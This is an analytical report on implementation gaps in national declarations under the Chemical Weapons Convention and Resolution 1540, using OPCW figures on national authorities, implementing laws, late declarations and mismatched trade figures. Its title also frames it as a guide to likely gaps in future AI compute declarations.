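# Gaps in national declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540, and what they predict for AI compute declarations

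## What must states set up and report under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many of the chemicals used in these weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so a state that joins must give up any chemical weapons it has and also declare the relevant parts of its civilian industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives and checks these declarations. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, aims to prevent terrorists and other groups outside state control from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It binds all states, including any that never joined the CWC.

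The Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 both depend on states to report on themselves. No treaty requires AI compute declarations, but they would use the same method, with a state reporting to an international body on the AI chips and data centres under its jurisdiction.

### Duties under the Convention

Two articles of the treaty, which the OPCW publishes in full, matter most here. Article VI covers chemical activity that the treaty permits. States may make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but they must take measures to keep the purposes peaceful, declare the relevant chemicals and plants, and give inspectors access. (Declarations about chemical weapons themselves, old weapons factories and riot control agents fall under Article III.)

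Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. The state must back this prohibition with criminal law that also applies to its nationals abroad. It must also name a national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW and organises the state's declarations, and inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. Laws that turn treaty duties into duties on people and companies are called implementing legislation.

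In a country with little or no declarable industry, the OPCW accepts a national authority of one or two people inside an existing ministry. A country with a large chemical industry may need a separate agency.

A state must notify the OPCW of its national authority when the treaty enters into force for it, and its initial declaration of relevant chemicals and facilities is due 30 days later. Article VII sets no deadline for passing the implementing laws, but a government that joins before legislating has only a month to pass a law, collect figures from industry and compile them. In practice, a state has to pass the law before it joins, or its first declaration will be late or will rely on whatever data firms volunteer.

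### The three schedules and the other plants

What a state must declare depends on the chemical. An annex to the treaty sorts "scheduled chemicals" into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often makes in bulk.

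A fourth and much broader group, the "other chemical production facilities", falls outside the schedules. These plants make large amounts of discrete organic chemicals, a class that includes most carbon compounds with an identifiable name and formula. Polymers do not count towards these amounts, and plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for national authorities, sets out the declaration requirements and deadlines for all four groups. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) plainly summarizes the requirements for Schedule 1. Declarations require less detail for more ordinary chemicals.

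| Category | What makes a site declarable | What the state reports about the site | Deadline for the past year | Deadline for the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Permitted production of these chemicals | Precise location, technical description, detailed activities | 90 days after the year ends | 90 days before the year begins |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne (depending on the chemical) produced, processed or consumed in any of the past three years, or expected next year | Quantities of each chemical, with the plant's capacity and activities | 90 days after the year ends | 60 days before the year begins |
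| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes produced last year, or expected next year | Location, main activities, a production range | 90 days after the year ends | 60 days before the year begins |
| Other chemical production facilities | More than 200 tonnes of discrete organic chemicals last year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Location, main activities, a production range | 90 days after the year ends | None |

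These yearly reports are called annual declarations. In one recent cycle, states had to declare planned Schedule 1 activity for 2025 by 2 October 2024, planned Schedule 2 and 3 activity by 1 November 2024, and all 2024 activity by 31 March 2025. If a state adds Schedule 2 or 3 activity to its plans, it must declare the addition at least five days before the activity starts. States must also give notice 180 days before a new Schedule 1 facility begins work and 30 days before any transfer of Schedule 1 chemicals between states.

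For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, the state must report national totals as well as data on individual sites. The totals cover how much of each chemical the country produced, imported and exported and, for Schedule 2, how much it processed and consumed. The state must also break down imports and exports by partner country.

### One figure, from the plant to The Hague

In a worked example from the OPCW handbook, a plant consumes in one calendar year 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution of a Schedule 2 chemical with a 1-tonne declaration threshold. Solutions of 30 per cent or less are exempt, but this one is stronger. Only the chemical itself counts, so the quantity is 65 per cent of 12 tonnes, which the state declares to three figures as 7.80 tonnes. The site is declarable because this is above the threshold.

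The CWC binds states, so a private firm has no duty to report such figures to the OPCW until a national law creates one. A state therefore first needs a law that compels firms to calculate the figures and hand them over. Britain's is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which covers companies, universities and individuals. According to the stated reasons for India's law, as reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, officials must gather data continuously, and to a deadline, from industrial units across the country.

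The firm then sends the figure to the national authority, which needs a legal mandate to demand it. Britain's authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It deals with about 350 organisations a year, which enter their declarations in its secure online database, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Firms can mark how confidential their data are, as UK government (2025) guidance for makers of organic chemicals explains.

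At this point the 7.80 tonnes splits in two. It appears in the report on the plant site, and it also goes into the national total for consumption of that chemical. The total is the harder part, since it depends on traders and small users whose own sites fall below the thresholds. In 2025 nine British organisations submitted Schedule 2 site declarations for the year before, while 253 supplied figures for the national totals. A law that reached only the big plants would have missed most of them. (Britain collects more than it must here, as it applies no minimum quantity to Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.)

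A state needs no further domestic law to send its declaration to The Hague, because the duty to send it already rests on the state. Britain sent its figures for 2024 through the OPCW's encrypted exchange system on 18 March 2025, thirteen days before the deadline.

The OPCW can then check the number in two ways. First, if the plant bought the solution abroad, the seller's government should have declared a matching export. OPCW staff compare the two countries' figures and write to both governments if the figures differ. Second, inspectors visit a selection of declared sites, essentially to verify that the declaration is accurate, according to UK government (2016) guidance for firms. For these visits, the state needs another law that lets international inspectors onto private property.

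A declared plant is open to such a visit only if it exceeds a second, higher threshold, which the treaty's Verification Annex sets at 10 tonnes for this class of Schedule 2 chemical. A plant that never uses more than 7.80 tonnes a year stays below it. If the manager forgot to correct for concentration and reported 12 tonnes, the mistake would put the plant over the threshold and could open it to inspection.

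VERTIC, a London organisation, helps governments draft these laws free of charge. Its guide *National Implementation Measures* sorts the measures into three groups. Penal measures make it a crime to produce or use chemical weapons. Control measures cover licences for scheduled chemicals and the power to collect data from industry. Enforcement measures let the state monitor firms, prosecute offenders and host inspections. The 7.80 tonnes figure depends almost entirely on the control measures, so a state that has only passed a criminal ban on chemical weapons may have no means of finding out what its factories use.

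### When a state has nothing to declare

Every state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must submit an initial declaration, even if it has no chemical industry. A government that can answer "no" to every question on a short OPCW checklist may submit the checklist as its official declaration.

Annual declarations follow a different rule. A state with no declarable activity in a given year may send a nil declaration, a statement that it has nothing to report. OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) notes that the Convention doesn't require nil declarations and that a number of states send them voluntarily.

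This makes a missing declaration hard to interpret. Suppose the plant with the 7.80 tonnes closes its production line, and after a few years its government stops declaring it. The OPCW can't tell from the missing declaration whether the plant has stopped production or the government forgot to declare it. For Schedule 2 and 3 sites, the OPCW handbook strongly recommends that states at least list those that have dropped below the threshold. For other chemical production facilities, if a state updates its list site by site and sends nothing about a plant, the OPCW assumes the old entry is still true. It keeps the plant on the list and may therefore send inspectors to a site that has stopped work.

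### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose measures on every UN member without their signatures. The resolution sets out three main duties and introduces each with the word "decides", the Council's term for a binding order. States must give no support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring, moving or using the weapons, and from financing attempts to do so. They must also set up domestic controls over the weapons and related materials, including secure storage, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

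Resolution 1540 uses weaker language for reporting than for passing laws. The Council "decides" that states shall adopt the laws, but in the fourth paragraph it only "calls upon States to present a first report" within six months, which made first reports due on 28 October 2004. The reports go to a committee of Council members that the same paragraph establishes, now known as the 1540 Committee. Summaries often blur the two verbs. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by a disarmament group, describes all UN members as "obliged" to report, which the wording does not support. Lawyers can argue over how much force "calls upon" has in a Chapter VII resolution, but on a plain reading, a state that passed every law and never reported to the Committee would have broken no binding order.

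The reports the Council asked for are also much looser than chemical declarations. A first report covers the steps a state has taken "or intend[s] to take", so a government with no relevant laws can report its plans. The UN 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* do not prescribe a template. States may write a narrative, fill in the Committee's matrix (a grid of the resolution's requirements), or combine the two. After the first report, states do not have to report annually, but they are encouraged to send more information when appropriate or when the Committee asks for it.

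A declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention contains facts about plants and quantities, which someone else can often measure. Reports under Resolution 1540 are harder to check. The *Report of Kazakhstan on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan to the UN, 2019), for example, opens with the country's support for the resolution and the principles of its foreign policy, which can't be compared with a trading partner's figures. Resolution 1540 also provides for no inspectors. A reader can check whether a law named in a report exists, but can't tell from the report alone whether anyone enforces it.

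### Five kinds of gap

An implementation gap is the difference between what an agreement requires a state to do at home and what the state has done. There are five kinds, and the example of the plant with 7.80 tonnes helps distinguish them.

1. No responsible office. The state has not named a national authority, so no official has the job of asking the plant for its figure. This gap arises only under the CWC, as Resolution 1540 does not order states to create an office.
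2. No legal power to collect data. The office exists and can ask, but the plant may lawfully refuse. Resolution 1540 collects no industrial data, and the nearest equivalent there is a missing law or control.
3. No declaration. The state owes a declaration and sends nothing. A missing initial declaration is clear-cut. A missing annual one is a gap only if the state had something to declare. A missing first report under Resolution 1540 is a shortfall against a request.
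4. A late declaration. The state sends it after the deadline. OPCW's *Status Report* of January 2025 discloses a generous way of counting: if a state sends one part of its annual declaration by the deadline, the OPCW treats the whole submission as on time.
5. An incomplete or wrong declaration. The plant is missing from the list, or the form gives 12 tonnes in place of 7.80. For a report under Resolution 1540, the equivalent is an account that leaves out required laws or misdescribes them.

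The OPCW can tell from its own files when an office is missing or a form is late, but errors are much harder to detect. Some governments have declared a Schedule 2 or 3 plant only after it had operated for several years, and inspectors have sometimes discovered on their first visit that the declarations for the earlier years were missing.

Most such mistakes are probably innocent, but they can still do harm. In 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, Tanzman and Kellman argued that if many states declare late or inaccurately, evidence of a serious violation could be "lost in the noise" of technical non-compliance. Their scenario was hypothetical, but it is a reason to count small failures as well as large ones.

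## How long did states take to name national authorities and pass the necessary laws?

Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention named a national authority fairly quickly, but many took well over a decade to pass complete laws. In March 2026, almost 29 years after the treaty entered into force, 62 of its 193 members had not reported having all the necessary laws.

The counts up to October 2005 come from the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005), except the 1998 figure for national authorities, which is a count of the entries in an annex to the OPCW's *Status of Initial Declarations and Notifications* (1998). That annex lists 118 states. The figures from 2013 to July 2025 come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), and the OPCW (2026) updated them in March 2026. The last two columns use different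 tests of whether a law is complete, so they don't form one series.

| Date | Member states | National authority named | Legal measures reported | Laws cover key areas (old test) | Laws cover all initial measures (2013 test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 87 | – | 0 | – | – |
| Dec 1997 | 103 | – | 24 (23%) | – | – |
| Nov 1998 | 120 | 82 of 118 (69%) | 40 (33%) | – | – |
| July 1999 | 125 | – | 43 (34%) | – | – |
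| May 2000 | 133 | – | 48 (36%) | – | – |
| May 2001 | 143 | – | 53 (37%) | – | – |
| Oct 2002 | 145 | – | 70 (48%) | 39 (27%) | – |
| Oct 2003 | 154 | – | 94 (61%) | 51 (33%) | – |
| Nov 2004 | 166 | – | 96 (58%) | 52 (31%) | – |
| Oct 2005 | 174 | 147 (84%) | 105 (60%) | 59 (34%) | – |
| 2013 | 189 | – | – | – | 107 (57%) |
| July 2024 | 193 | – | – | – | 128 (66%) |
| July 2025 | 193 | 192 (99%) | – | – | 130 (67%) |
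| March 2026 | 193 | – | – | – | 131 (68%) |

(The OPCW printed 38 per cent for May 2001, but 53 of 143 is 37.)

### National authorities

In November 1998, 36 of the 118 listed states had a blank in the column for national authorities. Eighteen of the 36 had been members since the treaty took effect, so they were 18 months late. A blank means only that the OPCW had no details on file, and some of these governments may have named an authority without telling the OPCW.

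States that had not named a national authority also tended not to have sent declarations. Of the 35 states with no authority on file whose initial declaration was already due, 27 had sent none, compared with six of the 81 with an authority. This doesn't prove that having an authority produces declarations, since a government that ignores one OPCW request may well ignore others.

By October 2005, 147 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 174 members had named a national authority. The number without one had fallen only from 36 to 27 since the 1998 count, because more than 50 states had joined in the meantime. By July 2025, Somalia was the only member without one.

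Naming a national authority is the easiest of the treaty's domestic duties, since a government can usually do it without waiting for parliament. But states that name one don't always go on to pass a law. Kenya and Niger had both named national authorities by November 1998, and in July 2025 they were still among the 27 states with no reported implementing law.

### Laws up to 2005

At first the OPCW counted every state that had told it about its legal measures, whatever those measures contained. By this count, the share of members that had reported passed 50% between October 2002 and October 2003, about six years after the treaty took effect.

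From 2002 the OPCW also published a stricter count, which included only states whose laws covered the areas most important for enforcing the treaty. In October 2005, 59 states met this test, about a third of the membership. Another 46 had reported measures with gaps, typically a lack of controls on transfers of scheduled chemicals. The OPCW noted that some of the 59 still needed detailed regulations before they could fully apply their laws.

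The share of member states reporting measures stalled twice, while the number reporting them kept rising. Between November 1998 and May 2001, 13 more states reported measures and 23 more joined the Convention, so the share rose only from 33 to 37 per cent. In the two years after October 2003, 11 more states reported measures and 20 more joined, and the share slipped from 61 to 60 per cent.

A new member adds to the total membership immediately, but it adds to the number of states with reported laws only after it has passed legislation and reported it to the OPCW. The percentage with reported laws can therefore fall when many states join at once, even if every government is working as fast as before. If all 11 states that newly reported measures after October 2003 had already been members by then, the share among those older members would have risen from 61 to 68 per cent. This is an upper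 limit, because the totals don't show how many of the 11 were older members.

Progress on laws was also slow, so growth in membership was only part of the explanation. In the 13 months to November 2004, only two more states reported measures and only one more met the stricter test. Just before this period, the member states had adopted a plan of action with a target of November 2005 for finished laws.

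In 2005, the OPCW explained that many laws were on their way. It said that about 150 states had made progress with legislation, up from about 100 two years earlier, and that 92 states had sent it drafts for comment. But drafts can go years without becoming law. In July 2025, 25 of the 27 states without a reported law had told the OPCW that they had a draft, and three of those 25 (the Gambia, Niger and Somalia) had abandoned an earlier text and planned to start again.

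### The 2013 criteria

In 2013 the member states agreed on a new test, because they considered the old one obsolete and ineffective. It consists of seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable plants:

- definitions of the treaty's terms
- controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports
- a ban on the activities that the treaty prohibits
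- penalties for breaking the law
- criminal law that also applies to the state's nationals abroad
- a legal basis for issuing regulations
- a national authority

The OPCW uses this test to sort states into three groups. In 2013, 107 states had laws that covered all the initial measures, 35 had laws that covered some, and 47 had reported no law. In July 2025 the numbers were 130, 36 and 27.

The rise from 34 per cent in 2005 to 57 per cent in 2013 could therefore reflect new laws, a new definition of a complete law, or both. Separating the two effects would require counting the same laws under both definitions. The number of states that had reported any implementing measures is a rougher guide, but the new criteria affect it less. It rose from 105 of 174 (60 per cent) in 2005 to 142 of 189 (75 per cent) in 2013 and 166 of 193 (86 per cent) in 2025. The 2005 figure also includes administrative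 measures, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, some of the apparent progress between 2005 and 2013 was almost certainly real.

Progress since 2013 has been slow. The number of states with all the initial measures rose by 23 in 12 years, or about two a year. At that rate, the 62 states that still lacked some of them in March 2026 would need another three decades, and perhaps longer if the easier cases went first. The count rose by only one between July 2025 and March 2026. The Marshall Islands had no reported law in July and adopted one in September, which would account for the increase.

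A comparison of the 1998 annex with the 2025 lists shows that founding members were more likely to have all the initial measures than states that joined later. In July 2025, 74 of the 87 founding members (85 per cent) had them, compared with 56 of the 106 later members (53 per cent). Lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference, since more than four fifths of the later members had joined by October 2005 and so had nearly twenty years or more. It seems more likely that the states most willing and able to carry out the treaty joined first.

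Even so, 13 founding members still lacked the full set of laws after 28 years. Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, Niger and Papua New Guinea had reported no implementing law. The other eight had partial laws, and one of them was Iceland, so the problem isn't confined to poor countries. Regional differences remained large. All 23 members in Eastern Europe had the full set, as did 26 of 29 in the Western group, 38 of 56 in Asia, 18 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 25 of 52 in Africa.

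A state can have all seven initial measures and still lack the power to collect figures from its factories. The legal power to demand a figure like the plant's 7.80 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical a year is one of the "additional measures", which apply only to states with chemical weapons or declarable plants. In July 2025, 118 states had reported full powers to collect data on the production, processing and consumption of Schedule 2 chemicals, up from 95 in 2013. Many of the other 75 presumably have no declarable plants and so don't need the law, but the OPCW notes that some states with declarable industry have yet to report any additional measures.

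By July 2025, 150 states had reported full penalties for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, but only 133 had reported full rules for collecting data on imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals. The initial measures require every member to have such rules, even those without a chemical industry. Transfer controls were already the typical weak point in 2005.

### How a complete law falls behind

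A law that is complete when a state passes it can later have gaps, because the treaty's lists of chemicals can change. In November 2019 the member states approved adding more nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect for every member on 7 June 2020.

A government's next step depended on how its law referred to the schedules. The OPCW found at least four approaches. Some states copy the schedules into the law itself, some into regulations or administrative orders, and some into a national control list of chemicals or dual-use goods. Others refer directly to the schedules in the treaty. A direct reference can incorporate changes automatically, if the country's legal system allows it, but a copied list must be amended. Until then, a firm that handles a newly added chemical may have no duty under national law to report it.

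By 31 July 2025, more than five years after the changes took effect, the OPCW knew of only 82 states (43 per cent) that had given them legal effect, whether by amendment or automatically. Another 12 were amending their laws. The remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW what they had done. Of these, 27 had no reported law, and so no list to update, while the other 72 had at least a partial law.

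Many states with complete laws by the 2013 test must be in this position. Since 130 states had all the initial measures and only 82 were known to have put the new Schedule 1 into effect, at least 48 had a complete law on paper and no confirmed update. In Eastern Europe, where every member has all the initial measures, the OPCW could confirm the update in 12 of 23 states, and four more were working on it. A state with an outdated list evidently still qualifies as complete in the main count.

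The 82 is a minimum, though, because some of the other states probably have laws that updated automatically and have never reported it. Only 22 states sent the OPCW any information on this subject in the year to July 2025.

### How reliable are the figures?

The OPCW relies on governments to describe their own laws. It asks every member for an update each year and generally keeps the old entry if a government doesn't answer. Only 53 states answered in each of 2014 and 2015. The number rose to 130 in 2018, fell to about 105 a year from 2020 to 2022, and recovered to 140 in 2024 and 136 in 2025. Most of the entries for 2014 and 2015 must therefore have been old, and some of the later progress may reflect laws that states had passed earlier but reported late.

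Only 9 of the 27 states with no reported law replied in 2025, compared with 127 of the other 166. Some of the 18 that didn't reply may have passed a law without reporting it, because ministries don't always tell the national authority about new legislation. If so, the official figures overstate the gap.

Other mistakes could make it look smaller. In 2025 some governments described their laws as less complete than they had in earlier years. When the OPCW queried these answers, some governments amended them. The OPCW attributes such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping. It can check some claims directly because 159 states have sent it the text of at least some of their measures, though the texts don't show whether anyone enforces them.

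The OPCW's figures for the number of states with legal controls covering initial declarations of industrial plants look wrong. They show 177 states in 2013, when only 142 had reported any implementing law, and 159 in 2025. It is unlikely that so many states repealed their rules, so the OPCW probably counted something different in 2013.

Small yearly changes in the number of complete laws may not show when states passed them, because the OPCW may upgrade a state in a different year. The net rise from 128 to 130 in the year to July 2025, for example, matches two changes in Asia, where the OPCW upgraded the Philippines and Samoa after reviewing their latest submissions.

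These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but they can't account for all of it. Of the 63 states without complete laws, 34 are on the OPCW's regional lists of states that sent updates in the year to July 2025, and the other 29 sent none. Even if all 29 had finished their legislation without reporting it, and every state rated as having complete laws did have them, more than one member in six would still have lacked complete laws.

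## How often were chemical industry declarations missing, late or incomplete?

Fewer than a third of the Chemical Weapons Convention's founding members met the May 1997 deadline for their initial declarations, but by the end of 2024 every member except Tonga had sent one. About a fifth of the states that send annual declarations still send them late. Errors seem more common than delays, since exporting and importing governments disagreed on 71 per cent of the 2019 transfers of scheduled chemicals that were large enough to compare.

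### Initial declarations

The OPCW's November 1998 list shows when each state's initial declaration was due and when it arrived. Thirty-four of the 118 states had sent nothing. One of them, Burundi, had until 3 November, the day after the list closed, so 33 were overdue.

All 87 founding members had the same deadline, 29 May 1997. States that joined later had later deadlines.

| Initial declaration, as of 2 November 1998 | Founding members | Later members already due |
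|---|---|---|
| Arrived by the deadline | 24 (28%) | 2 (7%) |
| One part by the deadline, another after it | 7 (8%) | 0 |
| Arrived late | 41 (47%) | 9 (31%) |
| Nothing sent | 15 (17%) | 18 (62%) |
| Total | 87 | 29 |

The 24 states include the United States, which left out its industry data. The seven that sent one part late include Brazil, India, Japan and the Netherlands, so even states with a large chemical industry and a capable civil service did not always submit a complete declaration on time.

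Most of the 41 founding members that missed the deadline were months late. Eight sent at least a first part of their declarations within 30 days of the deadline, including Spain, which was one day late. Iceland took until 27 October 1998, almost 17 months after the deadline. By the end of 1997, 68 of the 87 founding members had sent at least part of their declarations.

States that joined later did much worse. Only Nepal and Russia declared on time, each a day early. Four of the 18 that had sent nothing were no more than three weeks overdue, but Kuwait and Guinea were more than a year late.

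Founding members that had told the OPCW about their implementing laws by November 1998 were far more punctual. Of these 37 states, 19 met the deadline, and all 37 had sent at least part of a declaration by the time of the list. Of the 50 that had reported no law, five met the deadline and 15 had sent nothing. This is consistent with governments needing a legal power to get figures from firms. But some of the 37 may have passed their laws after May 1997, and well-organised governments tend to both legislate and declare early.

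Some states submitted incomplete declarations. Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritius, Mongolia, Nepal, Seychelles and Suriname had declared only under Article III, which covers weapons. Adding these six and the United States raises the number of overdue industry declarations from 33 to 40, about a third of those due.

By the end of 2023, only Tonga's initial declaration was still missing, and it remained missing in May 2025. A state has to make this declaration only once, so annual declarations are a better test of whether a government can keep collecting figures.

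### Annual declarations on past activities

According to the OPCW, 88 states submitted declarations for activity in 2023, not counting nil declarations, and 68 of them (77 per cent) met the deadline of 30 March 2024.

The number of states that declared on time hardly changed, at 67 for 2021, 68 for both 2022 and 2023, and 69 for 2024. Over the same period, the number of states that declared activity rose from 82 to 89. The share that did so on time therefore fell from 82 to 78 per cent, and the number that did so late rose from 15 to 20.

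The share also depends on when the OPCW stops counting. For 2024 it was 83 per cent at the end of May 2025, because only 14 late declarations had arrived by then. Six more came by the end of December, which brought it down to 78 per cent. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) adds one from Kuwait, which arrived on 30 March 2026. It was 364 days late. (The yearly comparisons here stop at 31 December, so they exclude Kuwait's.)

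Many delays are much shorter than Kuwait's. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia each missed the 2024 deadline by one day, and seven other states were less than a month late. Of the 20 late declarations for 2023, ten arrived within 30 days of the deadline and ten arrived after that.

Declarations are dated by when they reach The Hague, so the dates include time in transit. OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) warns that sending classified documents by diplomatic pouch can cause delays. The number of states using the encrypted alternative rose from 33 for the 2022 declarations to 41 for the 2023 declarations, but the number of late declarations also rose, from 17 to 20. Slow delivery can explain why a declaration arrives a day or a week late, but not why one arrives in November.

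Of the 17 states that missed the declaration deadline for 2022, 11 missed it again for 2024, including Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore. Belgium, Guatemala and Jordan were late for both years but met the deadline for 2023.

Declarations for 2025 activity were due on 31 March 2026, and 66 states with something to declare filed on time, three fewer than the year before. Ten of the 69 states on the 2024 on-time list, including Colombia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, were missing from the 2025 list, and seven others joined it. Kuwait, one of the seven, had sent its declarations for both years by 30 March 2026. Some of the ten may have had nothing to declare for 2025, but a state that files on time one year can't be assumed to do so the next.

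### Did the 2007 decision on timeliness help?

In November 2007 the Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that oversees the OPCW's work, adopted a decision on late declarations. It asked states to meet their deadlines and to tell the OPCW as early as possible if they expected difficulties. It also asked OPCW staff to publicise the requirements at regional meetings. The staff now send every member a reminder each January, and the Director-General reports to the Council on which states were late.

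The first annual declarations after the decision covered 2007 and were due in March 2008. The number of states that missed the deadline went up.

| Year of activity declared | States late, year by year | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 20, 20, 32, 31 | 26 |
| 2001–2006 | 36, 30, 48, 42, 26, 34 | 36 |
| 2007–2012 | 47, 34, 44, 38, 38, 39 | 40 |
| 2013–2018 | 22, 17, 14, 16, 16, 8 | 16 |
| 2019–2024 | 28, 22, 15, 17, 20, 20 | 20 |

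Lateness was slightly worse in the six years after the decision than in the six before it. The clear improvement came with the declarations for 2013, when the number fell from 39 to 22 in one year. The decision is unlikely to be the main cause, because the drop came so long after it and was so sudden, though six years of reminders and published lists may have had some cumulative effect.

These counts, however, include only states that declared late, not states that declared nothing. If the decision persuaded some governments that had not been declaring to start, and they declared late, the count would have risen even though compliance had improved. The fall in 2013 is also ambiguous, since a late state can leave the count either by declaring on time or by no longer declaring.

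The decision's request for early warnings has had little effect. Five states (Denmark, Ireland, Norway, Singapore and Ukraine) warned the OPCW that they might be late for 2022, and all five were. One state gave a warning for 2023 and one for 2024, making seven warnings in three years, against 57 late declarations. Three states gave warnings for 2025.

The Council has put little public pressure on late states. According to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), the Council "noted" the timeliness report for 2025 in March 2026. The minutes record no statement by any delegation on that item, though many delegations spoke about Syria and the use of chemical weapons at the same session.

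The number of states that declared late rose from 8 for 2018 to 28 for 2019, probably because the 2019 declarations were due in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic began. The number has since fallen, but it has not returned to the 2018 level.

### Why are forecasts more punctual?

States with declarable plants must also forecast their activity for the coming year. Far fewer of these forecasts are late.

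| Forecast for | Schedule 1 facilities on time | Schedule 2 and 3 sites on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 of 24 (96%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| 2025 | 21 of 23 (91%) | 37 of 39 (95%) |
| 2026 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |

The delays were also short. The two states that were late declaring Schedule 2 and 3 sites for 2026 were Türkiye, by three days, and Belgium, by four. For 2024, they were Belgium and Thailand, by two days each.

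Forecasts come from a different group of states than reports on the past, so comparing their punctuality doesn't show whether forecasts are easier to prepare. They may be easier, since a forecast needs no final production figures and omits the other chemical production facilities and the national totals. But most small states have no plants that require a forecast. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) lists 35 states as punctual, excluding those with nil forecasts, and they include China, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and the United States.

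Following the same states across both kinds of declaration can separate the two explanations. Thirty-seven states forecast activity at Schedule 2 or 3 sites for 2026. Of these, 34 (92 per cent) declared their past activity for 2024 on time, and the same number did so for 2025. Of the 52 other states that declared activity for 2024 by the end of December, 35 (67 per cent) were on time.

So most of the difference in punctuality comes from which states are declaring. States with Schedule 2 or 3 plants are nearly as punctual in declaring past activities as anticipated ones, and 17 of the 20 late declarations for 2024 came from other states. Many of these have little to report. Mauritius and Seychelles, for instance, declared only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals, and both were on time.

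The 95 per cent figure covers only states that sent a forecast, so it leaves out any that should have sent one but didn't.

### What the punctuality figures leave out

The OPCW counts a declaration as on time even if only part of it arrived by the deadline, but this changes the figures very little. The only such case for 2022 was South Korea, which sent its Schedule 1 data on 14 March and everything else on 11 April, 11 days late. Counting South Korea as late would lower the share of states that were on time from 80 to 79 per cent (67 of 85). For 2024, no state listed as on time sent any part after the deadline.

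The members that send nothing matter much more. By 31 March 2026, 90 of the 193 members had declared activity for 2024, 11 had sent nil declarations, and 92 had sent nothing. Nil declarations are voluntary, so all 92 may have complied fully with the treaty. But some may have importers or plants that nobody in government has looked for.

When a state that declared activity one year sends nothing the next, OPCW staff write to ask whether it still has anything to declare. They did this with nine states for 2022 and eight for 2023. If all eight had activity to declare, the on-time share for 2023 would fall from 77 to 71 per cent.

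But this method only works for states that have made an earlier declaration. The OPCW has no reason to write to a state that has never declared any activity, even if that state has traded in scheduled chemicals for years.

Individual cases show how hard the record is to interpret. Tunisia sent a nil declaration for 2022, then declared national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2024. Either the trade was new or officials had become better at finding it. Kazakhstan's declaration for 2022 had an entry for Schedule 3 plant sites, but by the end of March 2026 it had sent nothing for 2024. The plants may have stopped production, or the government may have failed to report them.

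### Do exporters' and importers' figures match?

A declaration can arrive on time and still be wrong. Trade figures offer the best check, because the OPCW can compare what the exporter and importer declared for each transfer.

In a worked example from the OPCW (2022), one state declares exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to a second state, which declares importing 20 tonnes from the first, a discrepancy of 35 tonnes. Smaller amounts are harder to compare because a state may declare a total of 11 tonnes as "<30 tonnes".

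Discrepancies in declared transfers are very common. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*, a paper from the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, cites OPCW data showing that states declared 1,603 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2019. Of the 817 transfers above the declaration thresholds, 581 (71 per cent) had discrepancies. The rates for other years were similar.

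Between 36 and 71 per cent of the individual figures were wrong or missing, assuming that matching figures are correct. The 817 transfers should have produced 1,634 figures, two for each. If only one government was at fault in each mismatch, 581 figures were wrong or missing, or 36 per cent. If both were always at fault, the share was 71 per cent.

The mismatches involved 92 states, but no more than 90 states declared any activity in any year from 2021 to 2024. If 2019 was similar, at least a few of the 92 had declared nothing, and the OPCW knew of their trade only because a trading partner had reported it.

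Many mismatches are probably harmless. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January can appear under different years in the two countries' declarations. Governments may also use different rules for what counts as an import. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes guidance from the treaty's members meant to reduce discrepancies by making states report imports and exports in the same way. Mismatches caused by different methods make the data less reliable, but they aren't evidence that anyone diverted chemicals to weapons.

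Mismatches between declarations make diversion harder to spot, even when every government involved has declared on time. With 581 mismatches in one year, a shipment that really went missing would look much like hundreds of clerical differences. Tanzman and Kellman worried about a similar problem in 2000.

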